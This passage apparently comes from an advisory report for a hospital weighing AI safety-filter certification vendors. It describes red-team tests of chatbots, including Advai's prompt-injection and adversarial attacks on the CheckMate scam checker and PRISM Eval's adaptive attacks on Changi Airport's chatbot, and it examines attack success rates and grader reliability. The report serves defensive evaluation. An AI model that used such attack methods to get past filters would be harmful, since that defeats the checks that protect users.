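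The sample scorecard also lists "jailbreak resistance" of 88% without explaining what the percentage measures. If it means that each independent attempt has a 12% chance of success, an attacker has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

AI Agent Certify sensibly recommends repeating the tests after a change to the model, prompt, tools, policy or data sources. But it does not explain how it converts a policy into tests or who checks the conversion, so the hospital would need to see the tests as well as the score.

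The company also issues "Trusted Agent Passports", according to AI Agent Certify's *The trust infrastructure layer for agentic AI*. The sample passport lists an agent's scope as "claims triage", its drift as "none" and its status as active and monitored. Raucle also uses the word "passport", but for a signed document that identifies an agent and states what it may do. Anyone can check the signature, but a valid one shows only who issued the document. Neither kind of passport includes an error rate.

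Y Combinator's *TrustAI* describes a three-person start-up from the investor's summer 2026 group. TrustAI tests agents in six areas, including privacy, permissions and security, and maps its results to existing schemes such as AIUC-1. The company promises to "verify every action before deployment", but no test can cover every action. Its description does not mention a proof and gives no test sizes or error rates.

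### Advai's test of CheckMate

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that contrasts with these vendors. The foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025. It paired organizations that run AI applications with specialist testing firms, which had to be separate from whoever built or deployed the application.

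One of the applications was CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service in Singapore. People send it messages they suspect are scams or false. An agent searches the web, opens pages and checks links until it is confident of a verdict, then writes a short note for the user. If the agent says a harmful fake message is genuine, that counts as a miss, as it would for a safety filter that let harmful content through.

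The British firm Advai tested CheckMate for four risks: mistakes in normal use, small changes to a scam that make the agent label it legitimate, attacks that stop the service from answering, and attacks that make it produce harmful content. The test had three stages, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

| Stage | Prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 450, of which 400 came from two public datasets of prompt injections | To get a first indication of weaknesses |
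| Attacks written by experts | 386 | To find new ways to make the system fail |
| Attacks written by language models | 380, sent repeatedly for a total of 1,112 queries | To estimate how often those failures occur |

Advai sent text, images, and images with captions separately to compare how well the system handled each. Every query had a code that identified its type, objective, experiment and repeat, so Advai could trace each result to its input. A simple program extracted CheckMate's verdicts, trained classifiers checked for toxic language, and a language model checked for disinformation and other harmful content. People also reviewed the results. The work took Advai 137 hours, including 115 hours of human evaluation.

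The foundation reports that CheckMate was resilient to a variety of attacks. It credits the system's design for this more than the choice of language model, because CheckMate reviews inputs and outputs separately, limits what users can send and receive, and handles one message at a time. The benchmarks were a poor guide to robustness because they did not capture how CheckMate's instructions and review steps changed the underlying model's behavior.

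The foundation also argues that scammers face a harder task than ordinary attackers, since their message has to fool both the agent and a person. A string of gibberish might confuse the agent, but the recipient would probably notice it. But this protection may be weaker than it sounds, because people use CheckMate when they are already unsure, and some of them will accept a wrong verdict from the agent.

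The case study gives the number of prompts but not the number of failures, so a reader cannot calculate a miss rate. Someone might call the system resilient whether 4 of the 386 expert attacks had succeeded (about 1%) or 40 had (about 10%). Even if the study reported the failures, the 1,112 queries would be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they repeat 380 prompts patterned on examples written by people.

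Advai's experience supports one reason for secrecy. The foundation warns that revealing too much about an application's internal design makes the application easier to attack. Swept AI could reasonably withhold such details too, but error counts reveal much less about a product's design.

### Other tests in the pilot

Changi Airport's chatbot is closer to the hospital's assistant, since one filter checks travelers' questions and another reviews the answers. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes two tests of the chatbot. The firm PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories of harm, using a program that rewrote its prompts in response to the chatbot's answers. A language model graded the answers from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful help), and scores of 3 or more counted as successful attacks.

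The case study doesn't report the attack success rate or PRISM Eval's usual measure, the average number of steps an attack took. It also notes that the industry has no accepted threshold for "sufficiently robust", so the airport had to interpret the results using its own expectations. This is less of a problem for the hospital because it has already chosen limits of 2% and 10%.

The second firm, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 conversations per topic to look for invented facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. It adjusted its automated graders over three or four rounds to match the airport's criteria, and people then checked a sample of the results. The case study describes this sample size as statistically robust, but even 100 independent conversations without a failure would only support an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate for that topic.

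The pilot also provides evidence against certification by software alone. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), about a road-safety chatbot, calls language-model graders viable "but unreliable without additional safeguards". According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the pilot's organizers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. A vendor that promises a fully automated certificate should therefore explain how it can certify a system without human experts.

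### Comparing the evidence

The next table applies the same criteria to the three main cases. Its entries for Raucle and AI Agent Certify are unconfirmed vendor statements.

| Evidence | Raucle | AI Agent Certify | Advai's test of CheckMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | Published: no call in a declared form breaks a declared policy | Claimed without detail: agents stay within their approved scope | Published: four risks, but no pass mark |
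| Method | Published, with code | Claimed without detail | Published in outline |
| Test-set size | Published: 720 attempts on banking tasks | Not found, except in a sample | Published: 1,216 prompts |
| Error rates | Published for the gate, not found for the text scanner | Not found | Not found |
| Grader validation | Not found | Not found | Claimed without detail: people reviewed results |
| Planted-fault results | Not found | Not found | Not found |
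| Outside replication | Not found, though the code is public | Not found | Not found |
| Independence | Not found: Raucle tested its own product | Not found | Published: a separate firm did the testing |

Raucle's published error rates come from testing itself. Advai was independent, but it has no published error rates. Either would give the hospital more to examine than Swept AI's public descriptions do. The row for planted faults is the most troubling, because a buyer cannot tell whether a clean report means the filter works or the tool misses failures.

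### Questions for the vendor

Before it signs a contract, the hospital can fill some of these gaps by having the vendor go through the planted-fault and grader checks on the hospital's own material. It should also ask the questions below and have the answers written into the contract, since a salesperson's assurance may be of little use after a failure.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
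|---|---|
| What exactly does the certificate claim? | The filter's version and threshold, the harms and traffic it covers, the attackers' powers, and maximum error rates with a confidence level |
| Does "verified" mean proved or tested? | For a proof, the property, the inputs and component it covers, its assumptions, and a proof that another program can check. For a test, a plain statement that nobody has proved anything. |
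| How many different harmful items did you use, and where did they come from? | The number of separate templates as well as the total, the share drawn from traffic like ours, and the steps taken to keep the items out of the filter's training data |
| How many items did the filter get wrong? | Counts of misses and false alarms at the same threshold, with upper limits, including results from failed or repeated runs |
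| Who attacked the filter? | The attackers' skills, knowledge, hours, attempts and pay, and every successful attack, with the method used |
| How often does your grader overlook a real failure? | A comparison with people who did not see the grader's verdicts, on many harmful answers of the kind we care about |
| Which planted faults did your tool miss? | The type and size of each fault, the results on clean copies, and the name of whoever planted the faults |
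| What happens when you detect a harmful answer in live use? | Whether the tool blocks the answer or only sends an alert, how long it takes, and what patients see if the tool stops working |
| Who pays you, and how often do products fail? | A fee that does not depend on the result, any financial ties to the filter's maker, and the number of products refused a certificate |
| Can somebody else repeat the test? | Logs, labels and test code for an assessor of our choice, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |
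| When does the certificate lapse? | A list of changes that require new tests, a deadline for telling us about them, and a public record of withdrawn certificates |
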